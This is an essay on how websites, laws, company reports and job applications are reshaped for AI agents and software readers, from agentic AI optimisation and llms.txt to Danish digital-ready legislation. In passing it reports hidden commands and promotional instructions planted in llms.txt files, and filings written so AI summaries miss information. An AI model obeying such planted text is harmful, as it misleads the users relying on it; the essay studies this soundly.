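Floridi, Buttaboni and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Optimisation (AAIO)*, start from Floridi's view that AI's success depends on how well people structure its surroundings. They ask, "Is the infosphere optimised to make Agentic AI successful?" They think it needs a good deal of work, which they call agentic AI optimisation, after search engine optimisation, the practice of changing a site so that search engines rank it higher. Agentic AI optimisation is aimed at an agent, which may compare several sites and act without showing its user any of them, rather than at a person who picks from a page of results. The methods include structured data, fast pages, llms.txt, well-documented APIs and MCP.

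Floridi and colleagues predict a feedback loop, which they call a virtuous cycle. Better-structured sites let agents complete more tasks, so more people use agents. Site owners then have more to gain from adapting their sites, and the agents improve again.

They also worry that the loop could exclude people as both authors and readers. AI systems could produce content for other AI systems with little or no human involvement, and an agent tends to give its user one confident answer instead of a range of results to judge. For example, a hotel's software might describe the hotel as ideal for families because agents respond well to the phrase, and a parent's agent might then recommend the hotel without either the hotelier or the parent having read the claim.

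Floridi and colleagues expect spam aimed at AI agents to be worse than the spam search engines already face. An agent may lack a human reader's critical judgement, outsiders can't easily inspect its decisions, and a manipulative technique could spread before anyone reacts.

They name several forces that may help counter this without heavy regulation. Users may prefer agents that explain their recommendations and disclose when a site has tailored content to them. Standards bodies could develop norms that separate honest optimisation from manipulation. Users could also challenge or override an agent's recommendations.

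I am not sure how much rewarding disclosure will help, since a user can do so only if the agent can tell that a page was written to influence it. Overriding an agent seems more promising, but it works only if people can look at the alternatives themselves on pages they can use. *Augmenting Interface Usability Heuristics for Reliable Computer-Use Agents* (2026) similarly argues that people will still need interfaces they understand in order to supervise agents and step in.

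### The same model with different interfaces

The first half of the loop, that better surroundings make agents more useful, is testable. In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 Turbo, then a leading model, 300 software faults to repair. The same model repaired 11.0% with the ordinary Linux command line and 18.0% with an interface designed for language models.

Some features that suit people made the results worse. In one version, the agent searched the files as a person does in a text editor, moving from each match to the next. It tended to look at every match and use up its budget, and it repaired 12.0% of the faults, compared with 15.7% without any special search tool. In the best version, the agent got a short summary of the matches and an instruction to narrow the search if there were more than 50. The success rate also fell to 12.7% when the agent was shown a whole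 file at once instead of 100 lines at a time.

Song and colleagues ran a similar comparison on websites modelled on real ones, including a shop, a forum and a map. Their agent, which used GPT-4o, completed 14.8% of tasks by browsing, 29.2% through APIs and 38.9% when it could use both. The quality of the API mattered a great deal. The forum's API was poor, and when the researchers added 13 functions to its existing 18, the API agent's success rate there doubled from 9.4% to 18.9%. On the shop's administration pages, where the API could not delete a review, browsing did slightly better than the API.

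These are old models now, but a larger experiment from late 2025 found a gap too. Steiner, Peeters and Bizer (2025), in *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML*, built four online shops and set 91 tasks, such as finding the cheapest graphics card of a certain type or completing a purchase. Four models tried the tasks in four ways. One way used a search engine that had copied the shops' ordinary pages in advance and stripped out the menus and code. These are the averages:

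| How the agent reached the shops | Tasks completed | Tokens per task | Cost per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pages | 57% | 241,000 | $0.52 | 291 seconds |
| Cleaned copy in a search engine | 68% | 47,000 | $0.10 | 50 seconds |
| MCP | 62% | 140,000 | $0.27 | 62 seconds |
| NLWeb | 64% | 71,000 | $0.10 | 53 seconds |

The savings in time and money were much larger than the gains in success, which were inconsistent. GPT-5, the strongest model overall, found the cheapest product more often through the ordinary pages than in any other way. GPT-4.1 completed every purchase through the ordinary pages but only 73% through MCP. The comparison also somewhat favours the machine interfaces, because they came with a search that matches products by meaning, while the browsing agent used each shop's own search box.

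The cleaned copy did best on average for finding products, and it required no change to the shops' pages. The search company did the enveloping, much as Waymo maps a street without altering it. The agent needed special functions from the shops only to fill a basket and pay.

### When changes made for people help agents

In *A Decade in a Day*, Wu, Tao and Guo (2026) studied interfaces that nobody had designed for the experiment. They gave the same agent the same tasks in older and newer releases of six desktop programs, including a word processor and a mapping program. The agent used each program's programming interface, not its screen. With both models they tested, the agent did better in every program's newest release than in its oldest. In the mapping program, one model's success rate rose from 33% to 65%.

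One task was to colour a map of countries by national income, in equal bands. In the old release, the agent had to build eleven bands by hand from poorly documented commands, and it failed after 33 turns. The new release has one command for equal bands, and the agent finished in 11 turns.

The developers made these improvements for human users and programmers. Clear descriptions and commands that match what somebody wants to do are useful to anyone, so adapting an environment to machines need not make it worse for people. Wu and colleagues then generated interfaces specifically for agents and tested them on a larger set of tasks. With one model, the success rate rose from 68.5% to 72.3%, with about 73% fewer tokens. Adding larger commands that each did a whole job raised the success rate to 74.5%.

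The studies use different tasks and models, so we can't infer a trend from them. But in 2024 a special interface raised GPT-4 Turbo's success rate by more than half, while in 2026 the main benefit of such an interface was a much lower cost.

### Agents that use ordinary screens

The generality objection predicts this, since a capable agent should be able to use the same screen as everybody else. Early agents could not do this reliably. According to *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), the best agent in the original study of OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks, completed less than 12.2% of them, while people completed 72.4%. An early OpenAI agent later reached 38.1%, but the company considered it too unreliable for running a computer. OSWorld is an imperfect measure of how well agents use a screen. Epoch AI found that about 15% of its tasks need only typed commands,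 and that an agent can do much of another 30% without the screen.

By late 2026, the gap between agents' performance through a screen and through an API had nearly closed, at least in one careful comparison. *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026) tested the same Gemini model with the same operations, available either through a screen, with mouse and keyboard, or through an API. The four kinds of task included finding a destination in a simulated building and marking an object in a video. The model scored slightly higher with the screen on two of them and with the API on the other two, and the largest difference was four points. Two years earlier, agents often needed numbered labels drawn over the screen to click accurately, but a general model can now write the coordinates itself.

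However, the researchers had built these screens themselves, with clear controls for each task and no cookie notices or adverts, so the screens were already partly an envelope. But Aggarwal and Welleck also cite a test by NeoCognition in which the strongest agents did at least as well through screens as through APIs, so the result is probably not limited to screens they designed.

Agents don't always use a special interface when they have one. *Screenshots or Tools?* (2026) cites a test in which even strong models that had MCP tools as well as the screen used the tools in only 36.3% of tasks. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) compared MCP with the command line, a text interface programmers have used for decades. Agents failed equally often with both, but the failures with MCP cost more. The scaffolding, which is the software that passes instructions to the model and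 carries out its actions, made a bigger difference than the interface.

Most agents on the web now seem to use websites the way people do, through a browser. HUMAN Security's *State of Agentic Traffic* (2026) reports that in April, AI-operated browsers produced nearly three quarters of the agent traffic the security company observed. The company may miss some agents that connect in other ways, but the figure suggests that agents can work without a rebuilt web.

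So the objection is largely right that agents *can* use ordinary websites, but they may not go on doing so. Someone making dinner may not mind if an agent takes five minutes to buy something, but a company that checks a million prices a day will want to use an API because it is cheaper. An API is also more precise, while working through the screen lets agents use old software that nobody will ever adapt. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* therefore recommends structured requests where they are good enough and the screen for everything else.

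### Who publishes llms.txt, and who reads it

Floridi and colleagues treated the spread of llms.txt as evidence of their virtuous cycle, because AI companies such as Anthropic and Perplexity had adopted it. By 2026 the file was fairly common. Common Crawl, an organisation that archives the web, found one on 11.72% of the sites it sampled for *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026). Rankability's *llms.txt Adoption Research Report* (2026) confirmed that 9.3% of the 1,000 most popular domains had the file or its longer version, but its results were inconclusive for nearly half of the 1,000.

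Very few machines read the file. *We Analyzed 137K Sites* (Linehan, 2026) examined 137,210 domains that use the analytics service of Ahrefs, a marketing software company. About 28% of them had the file, which is probably more than on the web as a whole, because these owners are unusually attentive to search engines. In May 2026, 97% of the files received no requests at all. Named AI tools made about a fifth of the requests for the other 3%. One of the most frequent readers was Claude Code, an agent for programmers, who often need to look up technical instructions. AI tools never requested the file from sites that didn't have one.

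Google's search team told website owners that they didn't need an llms.txt file, but days later its browser team released a tool that checks for one. John Mueller of Google explained that llms.txt was not meant for search and called it a "temporary crutch" for coding tools.

This is poor evidence for the loop, because site owners adopted the file without any reward from agents. Many of them may not have decided to adopt it. Common Crawl found that standard templates, mostly from website builders and plug-ins, had produced 68% of the files. Wix, a company that lets people build sites without programming, accounted for 41%. Nearly half of the files mention MCP, almost always because Wix inserts a line directing agents to its own MCP service. Wix made that choice for its customers, but the service could prove more useful than the file, since it gives small businesses an interface for agents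 that they could not have built themselves.

These files are a small-scale example of the double exclusion that worried Floridi and colleagues. Software writes most of them, and Linehan found that bots made 96% of the requests for them. This seems to have done little harm so far. Among 584,107 files, Common Crawl found 102 with promotional instructions, such as always to recommend the owner's product. It also found four real attempts to hijack a model with hidden commands, including one that told the model to bark like a dog. All four were apparently by technical people making a point or a joke. Common Crawl's method would miss subtler manipulation, and people have little to gain from manipulating files that are rarely read.

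### Agent traffic and blocking

Headlines about bots overtaking people are a poor guide to agent activity, because a bot is any automated visitor, and most do nothing like booking a flight. IBM's *The web's top user?* (2026) reports that bots made 57.6% of requests on the network of Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for millions of sites. Benjamin's *AI bots now account for 13% of all web traffic* (2026) reports a separate measurement, by the data company 51Degrees, that put AI bots at 13% of web traffic.

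Many AI bots are crawlers, which copy pages in bulk. Cloudflare's *Content Independence Day, one year on* (2026) reports that 52% of crawler requests in June 2026 were to collect material for training AI, up from 22% in the spring of 2025.

Traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms grew by 7,851% in a year, according to HUMAN Security figures in Fortune (2026). However, *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* (2026) notes that such agents were still a tiny percentage of the total in 2025. If they had made one request in every 100,000 before, an increase of this size would bring them to only about 80. Growth has also been uneven, with HUMAN Security recording a 14.8% rise in June 2026 and a fall in July. Searching and looking at products made up 79% of the agent activity it counted in June.

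Some website owners are trying to keep machines out rather than invite them in. *AI Bots and Robots.txt* (Calvano, 2025) found that almost 21% of the 1,000 most popular sites had rules for OpenAI's crawler in their robots.txt files in July 2025. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, reports in *AI preferences and opt-out signals* that 41.3% of the sites it sampled refused Common Crawl's crawler. Cloudflare (2025) found that robots.txt files banned AI crawlers from whole sites more often than they banned any other kind of automated visitor.

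These figures are about crawlers and don't measure how many sites turn away an agent that is shopping for a customer. The two call for different treatment, because a crawler may take a publisher's articles and send back few readers, while a shopping agent may bring a sale. Lù and colleagues point out that a robots.txt rule can't distinguish a crawler from an agent that helps a disabled person use the web. Common Crawl also found that some site owners had mistakenly written their refusals in llms.txt, where they have no effect.

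### Have pages got worse for people?

None of these studies measured whether adapting websites to agents has made them worse for people. To test this, researchers could use Wu and colleagues' method and give volunteers the same tasks on old and new versions of the same sites. They would also need to compare sites that had added an interface for agents with similar sites that hadn't, since pages can get worse for other reasons, such as more advertising.

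Most of the additions described here should be harmless in themselves. A visitor never encounters an llms.txt file or an MCP server, and the owner can delete either one. Better labels may even help people who use screen readers, because a screen reader can announce a button that an agent can identify in the accessibility tree.

The defences against agents are more likely to cause harm. Lù and colleagues argue that as agents get better at solving CAPTCHAs, site owners make the puzzles harder, and some people can no longer solve them. They also expect heavy agent traffic to slow sites down for everyone, and suggest that a separate interface could put agents in a queue so that people don't have to wait. Their argument implies that people could be worse off without such an interface.

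A more distant risk is that companies will neglect the pages people use. If an airline took nearly all its bookings through MCP, it would have little reason to keep its search form working well, and customers without an agent would still depend on that form. For now, most agents use the same pages as people, which offers some protection, because an airline with a broken form would lose both kinds of customer.

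## Laws drafted so that a computer can apply them

If legislators reword a law so that a computer can apply it, the new wording also binds the officials who decide cases by hand. An airline can keep separate interfaces for people and AI agents, but everyone in a country lives under the same laws. Since 2018, Danish ministries have had to draft new laws with computers in mind, under a policy called digital-ready legislation. The policy aims to make rules simple and clear enough for a computer to handle all or part of a case.

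### What the Danish parties agreed

All the parties in the Danish parliament backed the policy in January 2018, in a political agreement rather than a statute. The Danish Agency for Digital Government's *Agreement on digital-ready legislation* records two complaints about existing law. The law's many exceptions and vague concepts made it hard for people to tell which rules applied to them, and slowed their cases. Some public IT projects had also run late and become much more expensive because nobody had considered implementation when drafting the law.

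From July 2018, new laws had to follow seven principles:

1. The rules are simple and clear.
2. People and businesses can communicate with the authorities digitally, and those who can't have another way.
3. A computer can process cases fully or partly, which usually requires objective criteria.
4. Authorities use the same concepts and reuse data they already hold.
5. Authorities handle data safely and securely.
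6. New systems use existing public infrastructure, such as the national digital login.
7. Authorities can use IT to prevent fraud and errors, for example by checking claims against public registers.

The parties also say that legislators should use objective rules only where these make sense and the case needs no professional judgement. If computers took over the simple cases, specialists would have more time for hard ones, such as those about a child's welfare.

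The Danish Agency for Digital Government's *Guidance on digital-ready legislation* (2018) explains how officials screen a proposal. The ministry first checks its own draft against the principles and describes the practical consequences, such as new IT systems. If the draft departs from a principle, the ministry must explain why in the notes that accompany the bill. It then sends any draft with such consequences to a secretariat in the agency, preferably six weeks before the public consultation. The secretariat recommends changes, but the ministry decides whether to make them. Executive orders, the detailed rules that ministers issue under a law, must follow the principles too but don't go through this screening.

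### From an official's judgement to a registered fact

The guidance contrasts two ways of wording a condition. "Majority of the year" leaves room for judgement and interpretation, whereas "more than 250 calendar days per year" does not. Suppose that a benefit is available to people who live in Denmark for the majority of the year, and that three people apply:

- Anna lived in Denmark for 300 days.
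- Bo lived there for 200 days and worked abroad for the rest of the year.
- Clara lived there for 170 days, because she spent months abroad nursing her dying father.

Under the first wording, an official would accept Anna and probably Bo, since 200 days is more than half the year. The official might also accept Clara, because her home was still in Denmark and her absence was temporary. Under the second wording, a computer looks up when each person moved in and out, counts the days and compares the total with 250. It rejects Bo and Clara but approves Anna, who gets her money almost at once and would get the same answer in any town.

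Bo and Clara lose for different reasons. A majority of a year is 183 days, so setting the threshold at 250 made the rule stricter as well as clearer. Legislators could help Bo by choosing a lower number, provided they notice that the number is a political choice. Clara loses because the register doesn't record why she was away. A lower threshold might let her qualify, but her reason would still not count.

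A Danish law from 2023 replaced judgement with a single registered fact. Danes often have to apply for things through online self-service, and some can't manage it. Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Afdækning af indsatsen for digitaliseringsklar lovgivning* (2025), a review of the policy on digital-ready legislation, explains that each authority used to decide for itself what information to consider before excusing someone. Now anyone who is exempt from Digital Post, the official system for electronic letters, can ask to be excused on that basis alone.

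This clearly helps a person with dementia who already has the exemption, because they no longer have to explain the illness to every office. But someone who can read a digital letter may still be unable to complete a long online application. The new test doesn't help that person, who still needs an official willing to consider the difficulty. A registered fact therefore works well only when there are other ways to qualify.

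The guidance recommends a similar approach, in which officials study past decisions, turn the common patterns into fixed criteria, and keep discretion for a "residual group" whose cases don't fit. It also says that some decisions, such as how often a child sees each parent after a divorce, should remain a matter of judgement.

Denmark used fixed criteria during the covid-19 pandemic, when it paid 1,000 kroner to everyone who had received certain public benefits for April 2020. The payments reached about 2.2 million people in eight days, and anyone the register had missed by mistake could apply. The speed depended on a cut-off that officials could not waive, so someone who first needed benefits in May was presumably too late.

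### Laws that change to suit cameras and records

In these examples, the computer replaces an official's judgement about who qualifies. Danish legislators have also changed who is responsible for an offence and what an authority must find out before it acts.

Danish cities have zones that keep out older diesel lorries, buses and vans. The Danish Agency for Digital Government's *Evaluation of the effort to make legislation digital-ready* (2021) describes how cameras replaced windscreen stickers in enforcing them. A camera reads a number plate, and a computer checks the vehicle against the national register. Because a number plate doesn't identify the driver, Parliament made the owner responsible for a breach unless the driver accepts responsibility. This is enveloping in a strict sense, because legislators changed the law to match what a camera can detect. It seems a reasonable trade-off,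 since an owner usually knows who was driving and the rule makes it easier to keep polluting vehicles out.

A bill on debts to the state shows a more serious loss. If the state owes someone a payment, it can deduct what that person owes. The bill let the authorities do this without first hearing from the debtor or looking into the debtor's finances. The bill predates the 2018 agreement, but the agency's guidance presents it as an example for other ministries. According to the bill's notes, the tax authority had made almost 900,000 such deductions in 2012, worth about 6.2 billion kroner, and a tribunal had decided only 132 complaints, finding at least partly for the debtor in four.

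Hearing 900,000 people would be slow. But the number of complaints is poor evidence that the deductions did little harm, because people in serious financial trouble may not know how to complain or have the energy to. The bill offered a fast procedure for objections, but a debtor could use it only after losing the money. Whether the debtor could pay the rent that month no longer affected the decision to deduct.

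The authorities' own records can also be a problem. Olsen's 2024 presentation, *Leveraging the process of legislative drafting as a stepping stone*, describes interest rates, time limits, fees and rights of appeal that varied with the type of debt, as well as incomplete data about individual debts. Parliament later let the tax ministry apply standard assumptions where there was reasonable doubt about the data, and gave it more time before those debts lapsed. This avoided a manual review of several million debts, but debtors bore some of the consequences of the authorities' poor record-keeping.

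*Danish Digital Design and the Gradual Erosion of Technology Neutral Administrative Law* (2024) examines a Danish legal doctrine that digitisation leaves the substance of the law, and people's rights, unchanged. The camera and debt cases are hard to reconcile with that doctrine, because in each one legislators changed people's legal position partly so that a system could work.

Discretion also has faults. *Access to Justice and Digitalisation*, from nordics.info, notes that the welfare laws of the twentieth century gave officials much more room to consider the individual but made it harder for people to foresee what they were entitled to. Managers whom Plesner and Justesen interviewed for *From discretion to algorithms* described human officials as a source of mistakes, delays and bias. An applicant who is inarticulate, or whom the official dislikes, may do better with a computer that applies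 a fixed rule. Such a rule can still be unfair, but it will be unfair to everyone in the same position, which makes the unfairness easier to find.

### The double darkness

Someone has to choose the number of days, or decide which entry in a register will represent a person's situation. In *The Double Darkness of Digitalization*, Plesner and Justesen (2022) investigated who makes these choices in Denmark. They used 12 interviews with managers in the state administration from 2017 and 2018, and seven from 2019 with people closer to the work, including lawyers, a data scientist and a manager at a software company. They also read the official strategy documents and guidelines.

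The agency had designed its checklists and compulsory explanations to make responsibility clear, but Plesner and Justesen found that responsibility was scattered. Lawyers in the ministries were short of time and tended to see digitisation as someone else's job. Software developers wanted simpler rules and often had little interest in why the law was complicated. A mathematician described working out models, including what data to use, in a series of meetings with an official, out of view of parliament and the agency.

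One lawyer explained how a decision can end up belonging to nobody:

1. The developers send a lawyer 500 slides and ask for objections within a week.
2. The lawyer replies with a long list of reservations.
3. The developers tell the project's manager that the lawyers think the solution looks good, and that they have dealt with the reservations as well as they could.
4. The manager, who has little expertise in either law or software, makes the decision.

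Another interviewee, a legal expert at a think tank, said that "right now, the IT people have a lot of power". The developers had not asked for this power, and Plesner and Justesen found no sign that anyone was hiding things or deliberately avoiding democratic control.

Plesner and Justesen use the phrase "double darkness" to mean that the process is hard to see into, even for the people involved, and that it is ethically dark because choices that reshape public services escape political debate. The policy attracted little attention outside specialist circles. Their search of Danish media found 305 mentions of it, only 32 of them in national newspapers. They doubt that publishing more information would solve the problem, and want people to accept that these technical choices are political.

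The study is persuasive about how responsibility gets lost, but 19 interviews can't establish how often it happens. Plesner and Justesen did not interview members of parliament or people who had received an automated decision, and they did not compare digital-ready laws with others. Civil servants also made important choices out of public view long before computers. With software, though, a mistake can affect every case of the same kind. *Developing Administrative Law into Handling the Challenges of Digital Government in Denmark* reports that faulty programming has led Danish authorities to act unlawfully in some areas, and that new legal principles have developed in response.

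### Results so far

The agency's 2021 evaluation shows that the policy had a slow start. In its first two parliamentary years, the secretariat commented on 218 of 519 bills. Ministries were supposed to send drafts six weeks before public consultation, but only 10 of the 100 drafts in the second year arrived on time, partly because an election had shortened the year.

The share of drafts that met the principle on automated processing rose from 9% to 31% in a year. The principle was relevant to only 52% of drafts in the second year, so most of those met it. By 2025, according to Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, ministries were adopting about 80% of the secretariat's recommendations at least in part.

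It is less clear whether people are better off. For the 2021 evaluation, the agency asked interest organisations and researchers whether the policy had helped Denmark digitise while respecting citizens' legal rights. Half thought it had, at least to some extent, a third thought it had helped little or not at all, and the rest didn't know. The 2025 review concluded that the policy worked well overall, but that ministries varied in how carefully they identified the groups a law would affect. This variation is worrying because about one in five Danish adults has some difficulty dealing with the authorities digitally. Ministries were also still not revising their older laws systematically.

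The agency was evaluating its own policy, and most of its figures measure whether ministries follow the procedure. A better test would take a law that replaced judgement with a fixed criterion, compare decisions before and after the change, and count how many people like Clara lost out. It would also count those who gained, such as people who never applied under the old rule because they didn't know they qualified.

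### Similar programmes elsewhere

Other governments have borrowed from Denmark. According to the 2025 review, the European Commission decided to put all its new legislative proposals through a digital check from 2025. Germany uses five principles and provides tools for diagramming a law's procedures. Under a separate EU law, the Interoperable Europe Act, Danish officials have to assess whether binding requirements in a bill would hinder cross-border digital public services, as Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Implementering af interoperabilitetsforordningen* explains.

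Norway also has seven principles, but they concern how officials prepare a law more than what it contains. The first two are to work together and to involve users. Involving users looks like a useful correction, since a user might point out a problem like Clara's before the rule takes effect. The Danish review describes how these programmes work but doesn't measure their results, so we can't tell from it whether Norway's approach produces better laws.

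Under "rules as code", a more ambitious idea, officials write a version of a rule in computer code, ideally while they are drafting the legal text, and publish both. Under the Danish policy, ministries write ordinary legal text that programmers can translate into code later. Writing the two together would reveal hidden choices earlier. For example, a programmer who has to count days must ask whether the day of arrival counts, and legislators could answer before they vote. Anyone could also run the published code on invented cases to find out whom the rule excludes.

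But this would remove only part of the double darkness. Most members of parliament can't read code, and a court might have to decide which version prevails when the code and the text conflict. Officials would also still have to decide what vague phrases should mean. For a machine to apply "reasonable", they have to replace it with something more definite or send the case to a person.

### Durante and Floridi on computable politics

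In a Syndicate symposium on Floridi's work, the legal philosopher Massimo Durante draws a larger political conclusion from Floridi's account of games. He starts by contrasting football with chess, whose constitutive rules fix every permitted move. A chess player who misplaces a knight can use a cork instead, because the rules alone make a piece a knight, whereas footballers have bodies and intentions of their own.

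Durante argues that constitutive rules make behaviour in a space easier to compute. People can simulate how agents will interact, predict the results and train AI systems on them. He suggests that political space will change if governments and companies keep rebuilding the world in this way. Political space once consisted mainly of territory and borders, and it now also includes the overlap between the physical and digital worlds. Durante thinks a third kind is approaching, a structured space of prediction and calculation, and he asks whether this would fulfil "the modern political dream of a computable space".

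Floridi largely agrees, and expects more such restructuring. He warns that citizens may live under constitutive rules they don't perceive, and so can't understand or meaningfully consent to. He also fears that AI systems could blur the separation of powers by creating and enforcing rules at the same time. But he thinks the same structuring could help democracy by making complicated issues easier to analyse and showing where people agree or might accept a compromise.

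Denmark's benefit payments fit part of Durante's argument well. The 2020 payment counted as a recipient anyone the register showed as receiving a benefit in April, much as a cork can count as a knight in chess. Because the outcome of such a rule is computable, a ministry with good registers could also test it before parliament votes, by counting exactly who would be paid under different criteria.

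Digital-ready laws make the state's decisions more predictable, which is a smaller change than making citizens predictable. Defining who counts as a resident doesn't determine who becomes poor or ill, and Clara will nurse her father whatever the register records. People may also change what they do once they know the threshold, for example by coming home a week early to reach 250 days.

Floridi's worry about perception is partly right in this case. Citizens can't easily examine the choice of data and models that Plesner and Justesen describe, but parliament publishes both the law and the ministry's reasons, and "more than 250 days" is easier to understand than "majority of the year". The evidence of consent is also mixed, because every party in parliament approved the policy but few members of the public have heard of it.

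The Danish case also offers some support for Floridi's hope. One law made it easier for voters to sign a declaration for a political party by creating an online portal, and it kept a paper procedure for people who can't use the portal. A structured process can therefore help people take part in politics without excluding those who can't use a computer.

### If AI can read ordinary legal language

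Much of this drafting rests on the assumption that a computer needs exact criteria. The generality objection applies here too, because today's language models can read a statute, an applicant's letter and a doctor's note, and suggest how the law applies. If a machine can interpret "majority of the year" much as an official does, legislators have less reason to write "250 days".

The objection is strong where exact wording was only a convenience for programmers. But people also want clear rules so they can tell whether they qualify before they apply. A capable model doesn't help with that if its answer depends on how it weighs the facts. Nor does it remove the political choice that a vague phrase leaves open. If a ministry tells a model how generously to read "majority", the ministry has made a rule that is harder for the public to find than a number in a statute.

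The law also limits automation. According to the agency's guidance, an authority can generally automate part of a decision only if that part follows strictly objective criteria, so that nobody can doubt which facts matter or what follows from them. A model's reading of a vague law doesn't meet this condition, however good it is. European data protection law also gives people a right to object to fully automated decisions. A country can authorise such decisions in its own law, but must then protect the people affected, for example by letting them appeal to a person.

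AI may be more useful for restoring what earlier automation removed. The authorities stopped hearing debtors before making deductions because they couldn't consult hundreds of thousands of people in time. Parliament would first have to make debtors' finances legally relevant again, but a language model could then ask each debtor about rent, children and other debts, summarise the replies, and pass cases that suggest hardship to an official. Each case would take the official less time, so the residual group described in the guidance could be much larger.

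## Company reports and job applications written for machines

Danish ministries have to write laws with computers in mind. Companies and job applicants usually don't have to do the same, but many know or suspect that software will read what they write. If they change their wording to suit the software, they may also change what they say about themselves.

### Agre's capture model

Philip Agre, a computer scientist who studied information technology in institutions, described in *Surveillance and capture* (1994) how people's activities come to fit the computers that record them. He contrasted two ways of thinking about privacy. In the familiar one, surveillance, a Big Brother or a secret police force watches people. In the other, which he called capture, an organisation rearranges an activity so that a computer can track it as it happens.

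Agre (2001), in *Changing Places*, sets out capture in five stages. A library's lending system shows how they work:

1. Analysis: an analyst breaks lending down into basic elements, such as books, readers, borrowing and returning.
2. Articulation: the analyst works out a "grammar", which is a set of rules for the order in which these actions may happen. For instance, nobody can return a book that is not on loan.
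3. Imposition: the library gets people to follow the grammar. It might put an alarm and a guard at the door, so that no book leaves unless someone has checked it out.
4. Instrumentation: staff stick bar codes on the books and scan them at each loan.
5. Elaboration: the records pile up, and the library can use them for other purposes, from giving advice to checking on its staff.

This is enveloping applied to behaviour. A computer can't tell a borrower from a thief, so the library makes sure every proper loan includes a scan. Agre notes that this requires people to do extra work, such as filling in forms, swiping cards, using a controlled vocabulary or giving their documents a standard structure. The more structure a system imposes, the more it can do, but the extra work may slow people down or lead them to use the system only superficially.

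A designer who doesn't want to impose a grammar can let the system guess instead. Agre describes a public display with a camera, which treated a passer-by's glance as a sign of interest in the topic on the screen. A wrong guess did no harm. But once people realised that their head movements affected the display, they began to use glances as commands and wanted clearer cues so that they could control it.

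I find this the most useful part of Agre's account for understanding company reports and job applications, where often nobody imposes a grammar. Investment software estimates a company's prospects from the words in its reports, and the company can find out which words affect the estimate.

### Company reports after 2011

American listed companies file annual and quarterly reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator. Automated downloads of these reports rose from 360,861 in 2003 to around 165 million in 2016, according to *Corporate Reporting in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a summary from the NBER, an American economic research organisation. *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) examined whether companies had changed their reports in response.

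To measure machine readership, they used the SEC's server logs, which record the internet address behind each download. They counted an address as a machine if it downloaded the reports of more than 50 companies in a day. A company can't know who will download a report it is still writing, so they estimated the machine readership it would expect from the previous year's downloads of its reports. Their second measure was the share of a company owned by investors equipped with AI.

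Companies that expected more machine readers wrote reports that software could process more easily. For example, a table scored well on machine readability if its tags let a program identify its contents. An increase of one standard deviation in expected machine downloads was associated with a modest increase of 0.24 standard deviations in machine readability.

Their test for changes in wording relied on a word list for financial documents, published in 2011 by two finance researchers, Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald. Analysts had long measured a document's tone by counting negative words from a general dictionary compiled at Harvard. That dictionary worked badly for company reports because it classed words like "tax", "cost" and "vice" as negative, so every mention of a vice-president made a report seem more negative. Loughran and McDonald's list became a standard tool for software that reads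 financial documents.

Cao and colleagues found that after 2011, once the new list existed, companies with many machine readers cut its negative words relative to those that only the Harvard dictionary treats as negative. This suggests that the companies were writing for software, since better news or a more cheerful writer should reduce negative words of both kinds. A rise of one standard deviation in machine readership went with a fall of about 0.1 percentage points in the share of words from the new list. That is some 50 words in a 50,000-word report, equivalent to replacing "terminated" with "ended" every few pages.

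The effect was stronger in companies that needed outside finance, which had more to gain from a favourable reading, and in those with less reason to fear lawsuits. An earlier, 2020 version of the study also reported that executives at companies with many machine readers spoke on investor calls with emotion that voice-analysis software rates favourably.

Nobody observed the reports being drafted, so the motive is an inference. Companies with many machine readers may also differ from others in ways that affect the result. For instance, if they recovered faster from the financial crisis, they would have had less bad news to report after 2011, and the finance list picks up bad news better than the Harvard one. The published version adds a second test, based on the arrival in 2018 of BERT, a Google language model that takes account of a word's context. It again attributes the fall in measured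 negativity to machine readers. This makes coincidence a less likely explanation, because it would have had to happen twice.

The second test also bears on the generality objection. Companies seem to have adapted their wording to machines that can understand whole sentences, as they did to earlier machines, though we might have expected them to stop choosing words for machines at that point.

Machine readers are now much more common. PwC's *When AI becomes the reader* (2026) reports that 62% of investors use AI to analyse company filings and call transcripts. Some of the resulting advice would improve a report for anyone. *10 AI-Friendly Drafting Pointers for Earnings Release Drafters*, by the American law firm Cooley, suggests replacing "We expect growth to continue" with a percentage range and a reason. It also tells companies to keep their calls "human and honest", because investors use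 AI to look for evasiveness.

Bloomberg Government's *Investors, Companies Capitalize on AI-Parsed Financial Filings* (2026) reports that other companies now draft filings so that AI models are more likely to miss or play down information that executives don't want to highlight. A small investor who relies on a summary may therefore miss information they could have found by reading the whole filing.

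### How people describe themselves to an AI

Companies have lawyers and advisers who can find out how investors' software works, but job applicants usually have to guess how employers' software works. In *AI assessment changes human behavior*, Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025) ran 12 studies with 13,342 participants and found that people present themselves as more analytical and less intuitive when they believe an AI will assess them.

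In one experiment, 513 people imagined applying to a fictitious college. The researchers told a random half that an AI would assess how they approached an unspecified task, and the other half that a person would. On a scale from 1 to 7, the AI group rated their approach as more analytical than the other group did (6.00 against 5.59) and less intuitive (4.20 against 4.82). Both differences were a little over 0.4 standard deviations, which psychologists regard as small to medium. The effect also appeared in a representative American sample of 1,166 people, at 0.30 standard deviations, and was stronger among younger people.

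Applicants for an imaginary job lose nothing by saying they are logical, so Goergen and colleagues also used a task with a real reward. They asked 1,789 people to rank eight attributes, four analytical and four intuitive, by how well each described them, and used the rankings to decide who could join a pool of research participants. The positions of the four analytical attributes add up to between 10, if they take the top four places, and 26, if they take the bottom four. The median total was 18, the midpoint, for people who expected a human assessor and 16 for those who expected an algorithm, meaning that the second group typically ranked the analytical attributes a combined two places higher.

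The evidence from real job-seekers points the same way but is weaker. The researchers advertised two identical event-planning jobs on the freelancing site Upwork, one with an AI assessor and one with a human. On a scale from intuitive to analytical, the 278 applicants' self-ratings averaged 4.41 for the job with the AI assessor and 4.02 for the other. The site did not allow proper random assignment, and the researchers named the assessor in the question and asked applicants to convince it. In a separate survey of 1,421 people who had taken a recruitment company's game-based tests, those who more strongly suspected that an algorithm was assessing them also reported adjusting their behaviour more, but the correlation was only 0.12.

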